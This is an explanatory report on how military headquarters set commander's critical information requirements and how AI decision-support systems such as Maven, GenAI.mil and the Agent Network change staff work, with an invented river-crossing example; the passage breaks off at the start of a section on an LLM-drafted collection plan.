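# How AI decision support changes what military commanders ask for and how headquarters staffs work

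## How does a headquarters decide what its commander needs to know?

A military headquarters consists of a commander, who makes the decisions, and a staff of officers and soldiers who keep the commander informed, plan operations and issue orders. Commanders of large formations see little of the fighting, so they rely on information the staff gathers, checks and presents, and they tell the staff which information matters most. Since 2020, headquarters have begun to hand parts of this work to AI decision-support systems, which are software that merges data, produces insights and options, and helps carry out decisions that people make. The staff procedures are decades older than these systems, and the public record of them is mostly American.

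The procedures exist because a headquarters receives far more than its commander can read. Kellett-Forsyth reports in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, a 1993 monograph from the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, that the network American forces built for the 1991 Gulf War carried more than 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day at its peak. Kellett-Forsyth ties this to Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people can weigh only so many variables at once. Past some point, more information makes a commander's decisions worse. Bolton and Prescott raise much the same problem three decades later in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, a 2024 article in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. They cite a warning General Mark Milley gave as chief of staff of the US Army, that the volume and speed of conflicting reports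 can bring decision-making to a halt.

Under American doctrine, the commander approves a short list of questions that everyone who collects or reports information works to answer. *Commander's Focus Areas for Large Scale Combat Operations* (2022), a practitioner's article from From the Green Notebook, compares the list to triage.

### The staff and its planning method

An American staff divides its work among numbered sections. According to ARSOF History, a publication on US Army special operations, section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations and training, 4 logistics, 5 civil-military operations and 6 signals. Some larger headquarters have sections numbered up to 9. A letter before the number shows the type of headquarters: S for a battalion or brigade, G for a division or corps, and J for a joint headquarters, which commands more than one service. A division's G2 is its intelligence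 section, or the officer in charge of it.

The numbering varies a little with the size of the unit. At corps level and above, section 5 is usually the planning section and civil-military work moves to section 9, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*. An executive officer coordinates the sections in a battalion or brigade, and a chief of staff does so in a division or larger unit.

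Joint headquarters also divide planning by time horizon. The J33 runs current operations, the J35 adjusts the operations that come next, and the J5 plans the following phase. Questions about the next six hours therefore come from a different desk than questions about the next six weeks, and they go to different collectors.

Army staffs plan by a fixed method, the military decision-making process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual of 1997, sets it out in seven steps:

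1. Receipt of mission. A higher headquarters sends an order.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and the gaps in what it knows.
3. Course of action development. The staff drafts several candidate plans.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff plays each plan through against a thinking enemy, usually in a war game.
5. Course of action comparison.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks one.
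7. Orders production.

The headquarters sends out warning orders along the way so that subordinate units can start preparing before the plan is complete. The manual is out of date, but the process is still in use. The Army put the process into a dedicated planning manual in 2022, according to its *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

This method produces questions for the commander's list at two stages. Mission analysis shows what the staff does not yet know, and Bolton and Prescott want the headquarters to send out a first set of requirements with the warning orders, so that reconnaissance can begin while planning continues. The war game then shows which choices the commander will face once the fighting starts. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper by Pentagon trainers who observe large American headquarters, places most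 of the work of developing requirements at this later stage, when planners develop and test the candidate plans. The trainers advise against writing requirements on the operations centre floor once execution has begun.

### Critical information requirements

An item on the list is a commander's critical information requirement (CCIR). Joint doctrine, as Bolton and Prescott quote it, uses the term only for information the commander has identified as "critical to timely decision making".

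Current joint doctrine divides CCIRs into two kinds. A priority intelligence requirement (PIR) concerns the enemy or the operating environment, including terrain, weather and the population. A friendly force information requirement (FFIR) concerns the state of the commander's own forces. The 1993 draft of the Army's staff manual had another category for facts about friendly forces that the enemy would want to learn, but joint doctrine now leaves it out. Headquarters sometimes add categories of their own. In 2010 the NATO command running the ground campaign in Afghanistan began listing host nation information requirements, which concerned the Afghan institutions it worked with. Bolton and Prescott recommend the practice for multinational operations, though it is not in American doctrine.

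Any staff section may propose a priority intelligence requirement (PIR) or a friendly force information requirement (FFIR). In a joint headquarters, the intelligence staff (J2) collects the proposed PIRs and makes a recommendation to the commander. The plans staff (J5) or the future operations staff (J35) develops the FFIRs, depending on how far off the decision is. Planners do this because questions about friendly readiness tend to involve fuel, transport, ammunition and several subordinate units at once, and no single section has the answer. The commander then approves or rejects each item, and only approved items become commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs).

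Bolton and Prescott find plenty of guidance in the joint intelligence manuals on priority intelligence requirements (PIRs) but very little on friendly force information requirements (FFIRs). They think this is a serious gap because a commander can make little use of facts about the enemy without knowing which friendly forces are free to act on them.

### Decision points and the reserve brigade

Bolton and Prescott advise staffs to work backwards from decision points, the moments foreseen in planning when the commander expects to make a key choice. The staff first lists the decisions the commander will likely have to make during the operation. For each one, it asks what would have to be true of the enemy, which gives the priority intelligence requirements (PIRs), and then what would have to be true of friendly forces, which gives the friendly force information requirements (FFIRs). The staff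 puts the results in a decision support matrix, a table that links those conditions to the decision in the form "if, and, then".

An invented example, which later sections also use, shows the method. A division is defending along a river, with one brigade in reserve on the near bank. Once that brigade has crossed and joined the fight, the commander has nothing left to respond to a surprise. The enemy is attacking in two waves, and the second wave, or second echelon, is a fresh brigade waiting behind the first. The division commander wants to hit that fresh brigade while it is on the move, but only after it has gone too far forward to turn back or switch to another road. In the war game, the staff finds that the enemy brigade reaches that point when it passes a certain ridge, which the planners mark on the map as Phase Line Oak.

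| If (PIR) | And (FFIRs) | Then (decision) |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's second-echelon brigade passes Phase Line Oak | The reserve brigade has at least 80% of its fuel and ammunition, and two crossing sites over the river are open | Commit the reserve brigade |

The commander still makes the decision when the staff uses a matrix. In the status chart that Joint Staff J7 reproduces from operations centres, the last line reads "Then Consider Action #1", and the staff marks each condition above it as achieved, partially achieved, not achieved or not assessed. The marks show the commander how close the decision is. If the enemy brigade has crossed the line but the reserve has only 70% of its fuel, the conditions are not all met. The commander may still choose to attack, because waiting for the last tankers could be worse. Bolton and Prescott also say that a matrix helps to predict when the conditions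 will be met, but that the commander judges when to act.

Planners often add two columns, one for the risk of acting and one for how quickly the decision has to follow. Suppose the reserve needs four hours to cross the river and reach its attack position, and the enemy brigade needs six hours to get from Phase Line Oak to the division's main defences. A report that the brigade has crossed Oak cannot help if it arrives more than two hours after the crossing, however accurate it is. Staffs call that deadline the "latest time information is of value".

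Much of the benefit comes from what the staff prepares once it knows a decision is coming. Bolton and Prescott want draft orders, changes of command relationship and timetables ready for each decision point, so that the staff only has to finish and send them. They also suggest that a headquarters keep a standing list of decisions that recur in most operations, such as a shift of the main effort or a move to the next phase, each with its usual PIRs and FFIRs. They suggest rehearsing this list in training. When a decision turns out to belong to a higher commander, the staff tells the headquarters above when the conditions are met and recommends the decision.

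### From a question to a collection task

A drone crew cannot act on "Will the second-echelon brigade pass Phase Line Oak?" Somebody has to turn the question into things a particular sensor or patrol can see at a particular place. Bolton and Prescott describe a PIR as specific to at least one decision point, yet broad enough for the intelligence section to build a detailed collection plan beneath it. That plan splits the PIR into essential elements of information, which are narrower questions about the enemy, and into specific information requirements, which are narrower still. It also lists indicators, the visible signs that would point to an answer. For the reserve brigade the chain might run like this:

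| Level | The invented example |
|---|---|
| PIR | Will the enemy's second-echelon brigade pass Phase Line Oak? |
| Essential elements of information | Has the brigade left its assembly area? Is it taking the north road or the south road? |
| Indicators | Long columns of armoured vehicles heading for the river; bridging trucks near the front of a column; the brigade's headquarters radios transmitting from a new place |
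| Specific information requirement | Between 0200 and 0600, are more than 30 armoured vehicles moving west on the north road? |
| Collection task | A drone unit watches the north road from 0200 to 0600 and reports any column at once to the division's intelligence section |

The finished plan lists the unit or sensor for each task, when the report is due and who receives it. If the division has no suitable unit or sensor, the intelligence section asks a higher headquarters for help. Answers then travel back up the same chain. The drone crew reports 40 vehicles on the north road, an analyst matches this with radio intercepts, and the intelligence section tells the commander that the brigade is moving and will reach the line in about an hour.

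One sentence on the commander's list can in this way occupy several drones, a radar and a roomful of analysts. The J7 trainers therefore treat CCIRs as a way to ration scarce collection and analysis as much as to inform the commander. A careless PIR takes collection and analysis away from other questions.

### Pipeline, alarm and tree

Kellett-Forsyth traces the commander's critical information requirement (CCIR) to the Army's first automated command and control systems. In 1984 the Army's vice chief of staff ordered a study of the information commanders critically need. The Army's combat development agency at Fort Leavenworth surveyed every serving division and corps commander, put the results to a working group of generals, and published a list in 1985. The agency concluded that a division commander's decisions rest on a finite set of information elements. A second study extended the list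 to corps, brigades and battalions, in a format suited to automation. The Army planned to build these items into the databases of the new systems, but Kellett-Forsyth writes that the effort seemed to go into making the requirements fit the system "rather than the reverse".

The same agency then sponsored a study from the research institute RAND that rejected the approach. For *Understanding Commanders' Information Needs*, first published in 1989, Kahan, Worley and Stasz (2000) observed command posts at division, corps and army group level during 12 exercises and interviewed military experts, including doctrine writers and former commanders. They wanted to know why people in a command post pass information on and what the receivers do with it. They concluded that a commander carries a mental image of the battle, including its past and its likely futures, and seeks information to build, test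 or repair that image. Because the value of a fact depends on that image, nobody can rank commanders' information needs "a priori and abstractly", as they put it in a sentence that Erb (2004) quotes in *Network Centric Warfare*.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A survey can show that most division commanders want to know about enemy reserves and their own fuel, but not which of these a particular commander needs at a given point in an operation. Current doctrine draws on both findings. It still uses a list, but every commander writes a new one for each operation and revises it as the situation changes.

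Kahan and colleagues sorted the traffic they observed into three modes, and Kellett-Forsyth's monograph preserves their wording.

The pipeline is a "largely one-way transmission of information" in a set order and format, such as the morning briefing or the daily strength return. Erb, a US Navy officer writing at the Naval War College, says the pipeline is predictable but delivers news late, because news is held until the next scheduled slot. Kellett-Forsyth adds that information tends to be left out if the format has no box for it.

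The alarm works by exception, with an event triggering a report. The commander can set an alarm in advance by stating explicitly which events should trigger a report, or subordinates who understand the commander's image can set one on their own initiative. Alarms are timely, but people have to foresee the conditions that should trigger them.

The tree is an "inquiry-based, demand-pull means of searching for and acquiring information". When something in a briefing or an alarm looks wrong, the commander asks a question, and the answer prompts another, so the inquiry branches. Erb says commanders do this once they doubt their own picture of the situation. It is the most interactive mode and often the slowest, because questions may have to pass down through several headquarters before they reach someone who knows the answer.

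Kellett-Forsyth gives CCIRs as an example of alarms that a commander sets explicitly. The PIR about the reserve brigade fits well, because it is an instruction to interrupt the commander when that brigade passes a certain line. Pipelines and alarms both push information to the commander, while in the tree the commander pulls it. Kahan and colleagues concluded that an information system has to support both push and pull, and they recommended a hybrid design. They also recommended training that no software replaces, such as back-briefing, in which subordinates explain an order back to the commander who gave it. Their close observation of American exercises in the 1980s supports the three modes as a description of how command posts talk, but they did not measure whether commanders who relied on one mode decided better than others.

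Bernard Montgomery plainly stated the choice between the first two modes when he took over the British Eighth Army from Claude Auchinleck in 1942. According to a passage reprinted in Armchair General, a military history magazine, an officer woke Montgomery with the dawn report, as Auchinleck had always wanted. Montgomery replied that the chief of staff would tell him if anything was wrong, and that otherwise he did not want to know.

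All three modes appear in what Brigadier General Randolph House told Kellett-Forsyth about commanding an American brigade near the Iraqi border in 1991. The pipeline brought him detailed overlays of the Iraqi positions from national intelligence agencies. He set alarms every night. He drove to the knoll where his scouts and ground radar could see ten kilometres up the road from Iraq, and told the scouts to come to his tank and wake him if their equipment failed or they lost contact. He then called his operations centre and listed the other reports that were worth waking him for. The tree began when he wanted to know more about a five-mile trench that the overlays showed directly in front of his brigade. It was the kind the Iraqis meant to fill with burning oil, but it lacked the supporting positions that such a trench normally has. A drone flew over him each night to photograph the place,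 and day after day he asked for the pictures and did not get them. When his brigade finally went forward with bridging equipment to cross the trench, it found a newly asphalted road instead.

House asked about that trench because a detail did not fit. No list drawn up in advance would have included his question. The information that would have settled it existed, but he could not get it. He told Kellett-Forsyth that he was inundated with information suited to a four-star general's decisions but short of what a brigade commander needed.

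The 1993 draft manual tried to cover unforeseen events with a category called exceptional information, meaning news so urgent that it should skip echelons and go straight to the commander. Kellett-Forsyth could not see how this differed in practice from a CCIR and thought it only confused matters. Still, the problem is real, because an alarm covers only what somebody thought of beforehand.

### Where the practice goes wrong

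Headquarters were handling commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) badly long before they had AI. Bolton and Prescott draw on their own observations of exercises and on two American lessons-learned collections. The fault they stress most is writing requirements that serve no decision. A staff writes "Where is the enemy's second-echelon brigade?", the commander approves it, and drones are sent to find out, but the answer changes nothing because nobody has worked out what the division would do with it. Bolton and Prescott attribute this partly to two decades of counterinsurgency and peacekeeping, in which the range of activity was so broad that clear decision points were hard to find. Manuals also contribute, because they define a CCIR well enough but give so few worked examples that officers are unsure even whether to write one as a question or a statement. Bolton and Prescott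 recommend printing the decision point and its expected time beside every requirement on the list.

A second confusion concerns events that the commander must hear about but need not decide on, such as a soldier's death, a helicopter's hard landing or a guard firing a weapon by accident. Commanders want to know about these events at once, and often have to tell the headquarters above or prepare for questions from the press. Bolton and Prescott call such items commander's notification requirements and find that staffs regularly file them as CCIRs. Joint Staff J7 reports the same mistake with what it calls "wake-up criteria". It explains that most of these events are tactical and draw a senior commander's attention to matters that subordinates should handle. J7 recommends a separate chart showing who should be told about each kind of event, and how fast.

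Wake-up criteria and commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) are harder to tell apart than either source suggests. House's instructions to his scouts were literally wake-up criteria, and he counted them among his CCIRs. They also passed the doctrinal test for CCIRs, because a large Iraqi force on that road would have required him to decide at once how to meet it. The difference is whether the information requires a decision, and a staff can only tell if it has already thought about the decisions its commander may face.

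Sources disagree about how closely a requirement should be tied to a decision point. Bolton and Prescott want every PIR to support at least one. Joint Staff J7 considers that a tactical habit that no longer suits large headquarters. It argues that a theatre commander cannot foresee most of the big decisions precisely enough to write triggers for them, and learns what matters from long assessments and from talking to allies and officials, seldom from a report on the operations floor. J7 would therefore also allow requirements that only deepen the commander's understanding, including measures of whether a campaign is working. It warns that if a headquarters writes only triggers, its longer-range planners get only the collection and analysis that is left over.

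The disagreement depends on how predictable the decisions are, and the answer probably differs by level of command. A division can foresee the decision about its reserve brigade, down to the particular ridge. A command responsible for a whole region can foresee its decisions much less often. Under the broader rule, though, the list of requirements will grow, because almost any information deepens understanding. Under joint planning doctrine, the list should be short. Bolton and Prescott, who also want requirements that feed assessment, accept that the list may look long. They propose to keep it usable by ranking items against the next decision and the greatest risk, dropping those that have expired, and delegating some decisions to subordinates. Joint Staff J7 cautions that a headquarters that delegates a decision but keeps the matching requirement goes on demanding reports it no longer needs,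 which slows down the subordinate who now has to decide.

Other faults arise in keeping requirements up to date. Bolton and Prescott found that many units had no efficient way of reporting against their requirements as circumstances changed. They also found that headquarters failed to build PIRs into their collection plans, so drone flight schedules had little to do with the commander's questions. Staffs kept following the original plan after the situation had changed. Some armies now use software to track requirements, which addresses this part of the problem most directly.

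The US Army's own trainers report similar trouble in warfighter exercises, the large simulated campaigns in which it tests its corps and division headquarters. The Army holds up to five a year, each lasting ten days, according to the Mission Command Training Program's *2024 MCTP Key Observations* (2024). *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision-Making in LSCO* (2023), a U.S. Army paper on large-scale combat operations, reports that staff processes in several of these exercises often failed to meet the information requirements behind the commander's decisions. Weak planning contributes to the problem, since planning produces the requirements. The Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* describes a significant decline over a decade in units' ability to carry out the process in detail, and notes that they often skip steps when time is short. A later Army handbook, *Military Decision-Making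 Process*, still aims to reverse negative trends seen in exercises.

All of this evidence comes from observers and trainers, who rarely say how many headquarters they watched or how many got it right. Because their job is to correct faults, they will tend to report faults. But their complaint is consistent and goes back decades. When Kellett-Forsyth reviewed summaries covering three-quarters of the 1992 rotations at the Army's National Training Center, she found no reference to CCIRs. The Army had not yet formally adopted the concept, which may fully explain the absence. By 2023 the concept had been in the manuals for a quarter of a century, but the Army's paper on large-scale combat still left open whether the gap between doctrine and practice came from how staffs applied the doctrine, how the Army trained them, or the doctrine itself.

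## Which AI systems do headquarters use, and what do they do with information?

No definition of an AI decision-support system is standard, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe such a system by six functions:

- Ingest: the software takes in sensor reports, imagery, unit positions, weather, supply figures, orders and briefings as they arrive, and connects them in a continuously updated knowledge base.
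- Generate: it produces information suited to each user's job. An air defender sees aircraft that might be a threat and the units able to intercept them, while a logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition first.
- Enable: users build their own displays, reports and workflows, and rebuild them when the situation or the commander's needs change.
- Automate: once a person has decided, the software does much of the paperwork. It can format and send a fire order, or draft a situation report or a fragmentary order, which is a short change to an existing order.
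- Share: other authorised users see all or part of the same knowledge base. The software can filter it by classification and send the most important items first over a weak link.
- Interface: the system exchanges data directly with other military software, so nobody has to retype it. The US Army's version of the Maven Smart System, the most widely used American system, connects in this way to the program that controls the Army's artillery.

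Much of the benefit comes from ordinary data management rather than AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think good databases, conventional software and AI in limited roles can solve most of the problems they studied.

### One report on its way to the commander

The example of the invented division on the river shows how these functions work together. At 0300 the division's drone films a column on the north road. An image-recognition model marks 40 shapes as armoured vehicles and attaches a time, a position and a confidence score. The system compares the sighting with the data it already has on that area, including a radio intercept from ten minutes earlier and a satellite picture of the enemy brigade's assembly area. It proposes that the column is the second-echelon brigade, and an analyst agrees.

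The system then updates its record for that brigade with a new position, direction and speed, and keeps links to the video and the intercept. Every display that uses the record changes too. The brigade's symbol on the commander's screen moves towards Phase Line Oak, with an estimated arrival in about an hour. The record for the reserve brigade, which has 70% of its fuel, is beside it.

A headquarters that files separate reports stores these facts in four places: the sighting in the intelligence log, the intercept in a more highly classified file, the fuel figure in a logistics spreadsheet, and the state of the crossing sites on an engineer's slide. Even if all four are correct, they can't inform the decision about the reserve until somebody finds them and puts them together. Linking the data by object brings them together in advance, because each new fact goes into the record of the brigade,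 bridge or road it describes.

Separate files also become inconsistent. American air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how classification rules and poor communications often force them to edit different copies. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another is still using yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb civilians or friendly troops.

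The US Marine Corps has made this change for one routine document, the situation report. Units at each level used to write a narrative report and combine it by hand with the reports from units below them. In June 2026 the Marine Corps announced that units would instead enter structured data in an application called the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), which runs inside Maven (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026). ODIN uses AI to add up figures on personnel, equipment and supplies, and shows the totals on one dashboard. The order, *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026), set the changeover for 7 July and required commanders to activate their Maven licences in time. The Marine Corps expects ODIN to save commanders time, but its announcement does not include a measurement of how much.

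Working this way has drawbacks. Kellett-Forsyth's point that people leave out whatever has no box in a fixed format applies to structured data at least as much as to the morning briefing. A battalion that would once have written "the trench looks wrong" may now report only its vehicles and fuel. Linked records also spread mistakes. If the analyst at the river accepts a match that links the column to the wrong brigade, every screen in the division shows the same error, whereas separate reports might have contradicted each other and made somebody ask why.

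### The kinds of AI involved

"AI" covers several techniques in these systems, and they suit different questions.

| Kind of AI | What it does | A question it could help with at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Finds and labels objects in video and pictures | Are there armoured vehicles on the north road? |
| Data fusion | Matches reports from several sources to one object | Is this column the enemy's second-echelon brigade? |
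| Optimisation | Searches for the best plan within stated limits | Which trucks and roads would get the reserve brigade to 80% of its fuel soonest? |
| Large language model (LLM) | Summarises, answers questions about and drafts text | What do the night's reports tell us about the two crossing sites? |
| AI agent | Carries out several steps without a prompt for each | Has anything since midnight changed the conditions for committing the reserve, and which units need to know? |

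The commander still decides whether to commit the reserve. The techniques also fail in different ways. An image-recognition model trained on pictures of Europe in winter may miss tanks in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that these models can give a wrong label with high confidence, so the confidence score is a weak safeguard.

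Optimisation has a long record outside the armed forces. Parcel companies use it every day to match packages, vehicles and routes, and to rework the whole schedule when an urgent package arrives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using the same mathematics to plan ammunition deliveries to artillery units and to assign aircraft to targets. The method works only if the data are complete. In one of their examples, the software finds two available aircraft that can carry a particular missile and two pilots to fly them, but the pilots' qualifications are in the squadron's own files. Until someone contacts the squadron, the plan may assign pilots who are not qualified to fire the missile.

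LLMs are the most flexible of these tools, but their output sometimes includes made-up facts. *Beyond Targeting* therefore assigns them narrow tasks, such as producing a version of an order that is safe to release to a partner nation. An officer can check that version against the original order much more easily than a summary against several hundred reports.

### How Maven spread

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone imagery, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026, reprinting Reuters). The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was the first fighting headquarters to use the system. In 2020 the corps commander, Michael Kurilla, directed the corps to become the Army's first AI-enabled corps, and it started a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. John Cogbill, a general who joined the corps later,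 told MeriTalk (2024) that Scarlet Dragon was at first only a fires exercise. Software took in surveillance data, picked out possible targets and passed them digitally to a unit that could shoot.

The first test with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan described it as showing "the art of the possible". Soldiers then worked on the software alongside engineers from technology companies. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents this partnership as a model for the rest of the department. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and its use there led to the often repeated claim that 20 people could do what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

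Maven spread next to the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run American operations in a region, such as Europe, or in a field, such as transport. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract of May 2024 was meant to bring Maven to thousands of users at five of these commands. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling for the system to about $1.3 billion. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

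The number of users rose even faster. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then oversaw Maven, counted 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

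In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. That status gives it stable long-term funding and makes it easier for all the services to adopt. Feinberg also moved oversight from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and made the Army responsible for future contracting. Maven began as an imagery system, but by then it had wider uses. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the head of the AI office says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

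NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Its procurement agency, NCIA, announced the purchase in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). A year later the software was running at the alliance's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at its command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, with the command in Norfolk, Virginia, due to follow in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanning what it can do for us". NATO reported that the system reached full technical operational capability in June 2026. This means the software meets the command's requirements, but not necessarily that staffs have learned to use it well.

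The Marine Corps moved from limited to general access in about 14 months. The first licence, issued in August 2025, covered named commands on the military's secret network (U.S. Marine Corps, *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*). A wider licence took effect on 1 October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that it lets personnel at any echelon of the covered commands, which now include the reserves, have accounts on every network they may use. Use still lags behind access. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, cites a Marine Corps figure of about 5,500 Marines using the system in the month before an August summit, in a service with roughly 170,000 people on active duty.

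Most of what officials have published about Maven in operations concerns targeting. Terrill cites their statement that the military used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the campaign. Officials also report that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the output any commander used.

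### Other American systems

Next Generation Command and Control is the US Army's programme to carry information on every part of a battle, from artillery to supply, between corps headquarters and companies in the field. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), an official Army article, describes prototypes in the 4th and 25th Divisions. In the 4th Division, AI models review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander decides whether to fire. The Army also wants the software to cut the time staffs spend sorting data from a growing number of digital tools. It scheduled a division-scale trial against a live opposing force for July 2026. Palantir, Maven's main builder, also supplies software for the programme's data layer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, so the programme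 is less of a rival to Maven than its separate name suggests.

GenAI.mil is a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial LLMs. It opened in December 2025 and had over 1.2 million users by April 2026, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. The version that Marines first received could hold a conversation, read uploaded files, search the web and look up passages in documents before answering. Links to Marine Corps data and to more highly classified networks were planned but not yet available, according to a summary of the service's guidance on the Semper Admin Portal. An officer could therefore upload a 60-page order and ask for its main tasks, but could not use the tool to look up how much fuel the reserve brigade had. The guidance warns that output may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and makes the user responsible for checking it.

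In March 2026, the U.S. Department of War added a tool for building AI agents to GenAI.mil. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes a tool that all three million of its personnel can use, without coding, for jobs such as writing after-action reports. Personnel built more than 100,000 agents within five weeks, according to the Potomac Officers Club, but nobody has published how many of these do useful work.

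The Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is meant to help commanders make decisions. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds", according to the U.S. Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The first users are the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and the main suppliers are Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The department states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders make every decision. The stated speed applies only to producing options, and someone still has to judge whether they are sound.

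Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports doubts about the agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that an LLM performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), and so cannot be reliable on tasks that need more. This limit matters less for an agent, which can work through a long task over many tokens and hand calculations to ordinary programs. A defence intelligence security official thought it would be nearly impossible to govern all the agents that many Pentagon offices are building for themselves.

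### Ukraine, Britain and China

Ukraine's Delta is a digital map that combines sightings from drones, satellites and troops so that units and headquarters can work from the same picture. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Maven and with Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, because all of them gather intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets. They describe Ukraine and Israel as adopting AI systems, and China as experimenting with strategic and tactical ones. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a 2027 target for a network comparable to Delta, a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

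### Data, connections and suppliers

Headquarters often cannot get the data these systems need. At nearly every American command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system behind its targeting and decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard software as the easier part of the problem. The facts already exist, but in a squadron's spreadsheet, a depot's records or one person's memory. The people who keep this information are often reluctant to share it, because others may misread it or find mistakes. A Pentagon review called for common data standards 20 years ago, and in a January 2026 memorandum Secretary Pete Hegseth was still ordering the services to open up their data.

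The gap in shared data is much wider for friendly forces than for the enemy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that the American military has become good at sharing intelligence and the locations of its own units in near-real time, but has made little progress with data on ammunition stocks, trucks and drivers, spare parts or pilots' qualifications. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, similarly acknowledged at the conference Harper covered that the department is "really good" at tactical uses but has yet to connect its logistics data.

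This makes priority intelligence requirements (PIRs) easier to automate than friendly force information requirements (FFIRs), which Bolton and Prescott already thought staffs neglected. At the river, the system might show within minutes that the enemy brigade has passed Phase Line Oak, while the reserve's fuel figure comes from the previous evening's supply report. Such reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The decision depends on both facts, so the older one limits how fast the commander can safely act.

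Connections are worse and computing power is more limited closer to the front. Heininger quotes Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, as saying that AI at the strategic level has almost no limits on storage and computing, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

Running the software on forward equipment keeps it working when the link to the rear fails, but limits what it can do. Vincent (2026), reporting on a Marine Corps workshop in April, lists the constraints as size, weight, power, cooling, mobility and the heat that an enemy can detect, and notes that forward systems often run smaller, less capable models. A battalion may therefore get worse answers than its division from what looks like the same tool. The U.S. Marine Corps has tried to reduce the problem with a mesh network, in which data can take another route when one link fails,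 and used one to feed Maven's shared picture in a 2026 exercise with the Army.

Secure computing is scarce in the rear as well. Mazol said at the September conference that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones.

Headquarters also depend on companies that can fall out with the government. Maven has used Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026 after a months-long dispute over the model's safety guardrails. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026), the department signed agreements in May with seven other companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. NATO's version of Maven can run any AI model, including those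 of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

Having several models to choose from protects a headquarters if it loses access to one, though the replacement may summarise the same reports differently, so staff would have to repeat their tests. It does less to reduce dependence on Palantir, whose platform links the data and holds the displays that staffs have built on it.

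## How are priority requirements set, tracked and revised when decisions come faster?

Setting requirements mostly means reading long orders and writing questions, indicators and collection tasks, and LLMs can help with all of this. In an experiment reported in Small Wars Journal, AI sped up mission analysis, particularly the text-heavy tasks, and made up for missing expertise, but people still had to check whether the results were realistic.

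The 3rd Brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division used AI for the same step in April 2026, during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that one tool pulled the tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines out of the division's order faster and with fewer mistakes than officers reading it themselves. But the officers also caught their AI tools reversing phase lines and inventing names for control measures, the lines and areas on a map that regulate movement. If the model had swapped Phase Line Oak with the line behind it, a PIR about Oak would send the drones to the wrong place. The mistakes came in fluent, correctly formatted text, so it took someone who knew the plan to notice them.

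### A collection plan drafted by an LLM

The most detailed description of an LLM building a collection plan is in *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026). It covers the work of a group of students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, where Noll was a student and McConnell teaches. The group had an intelligence exercise coming up and no intelligence officer, so it wrote a set of "skills" for Claude. A skill is a file of instructions and examples that the model loads for a particular kind of task.

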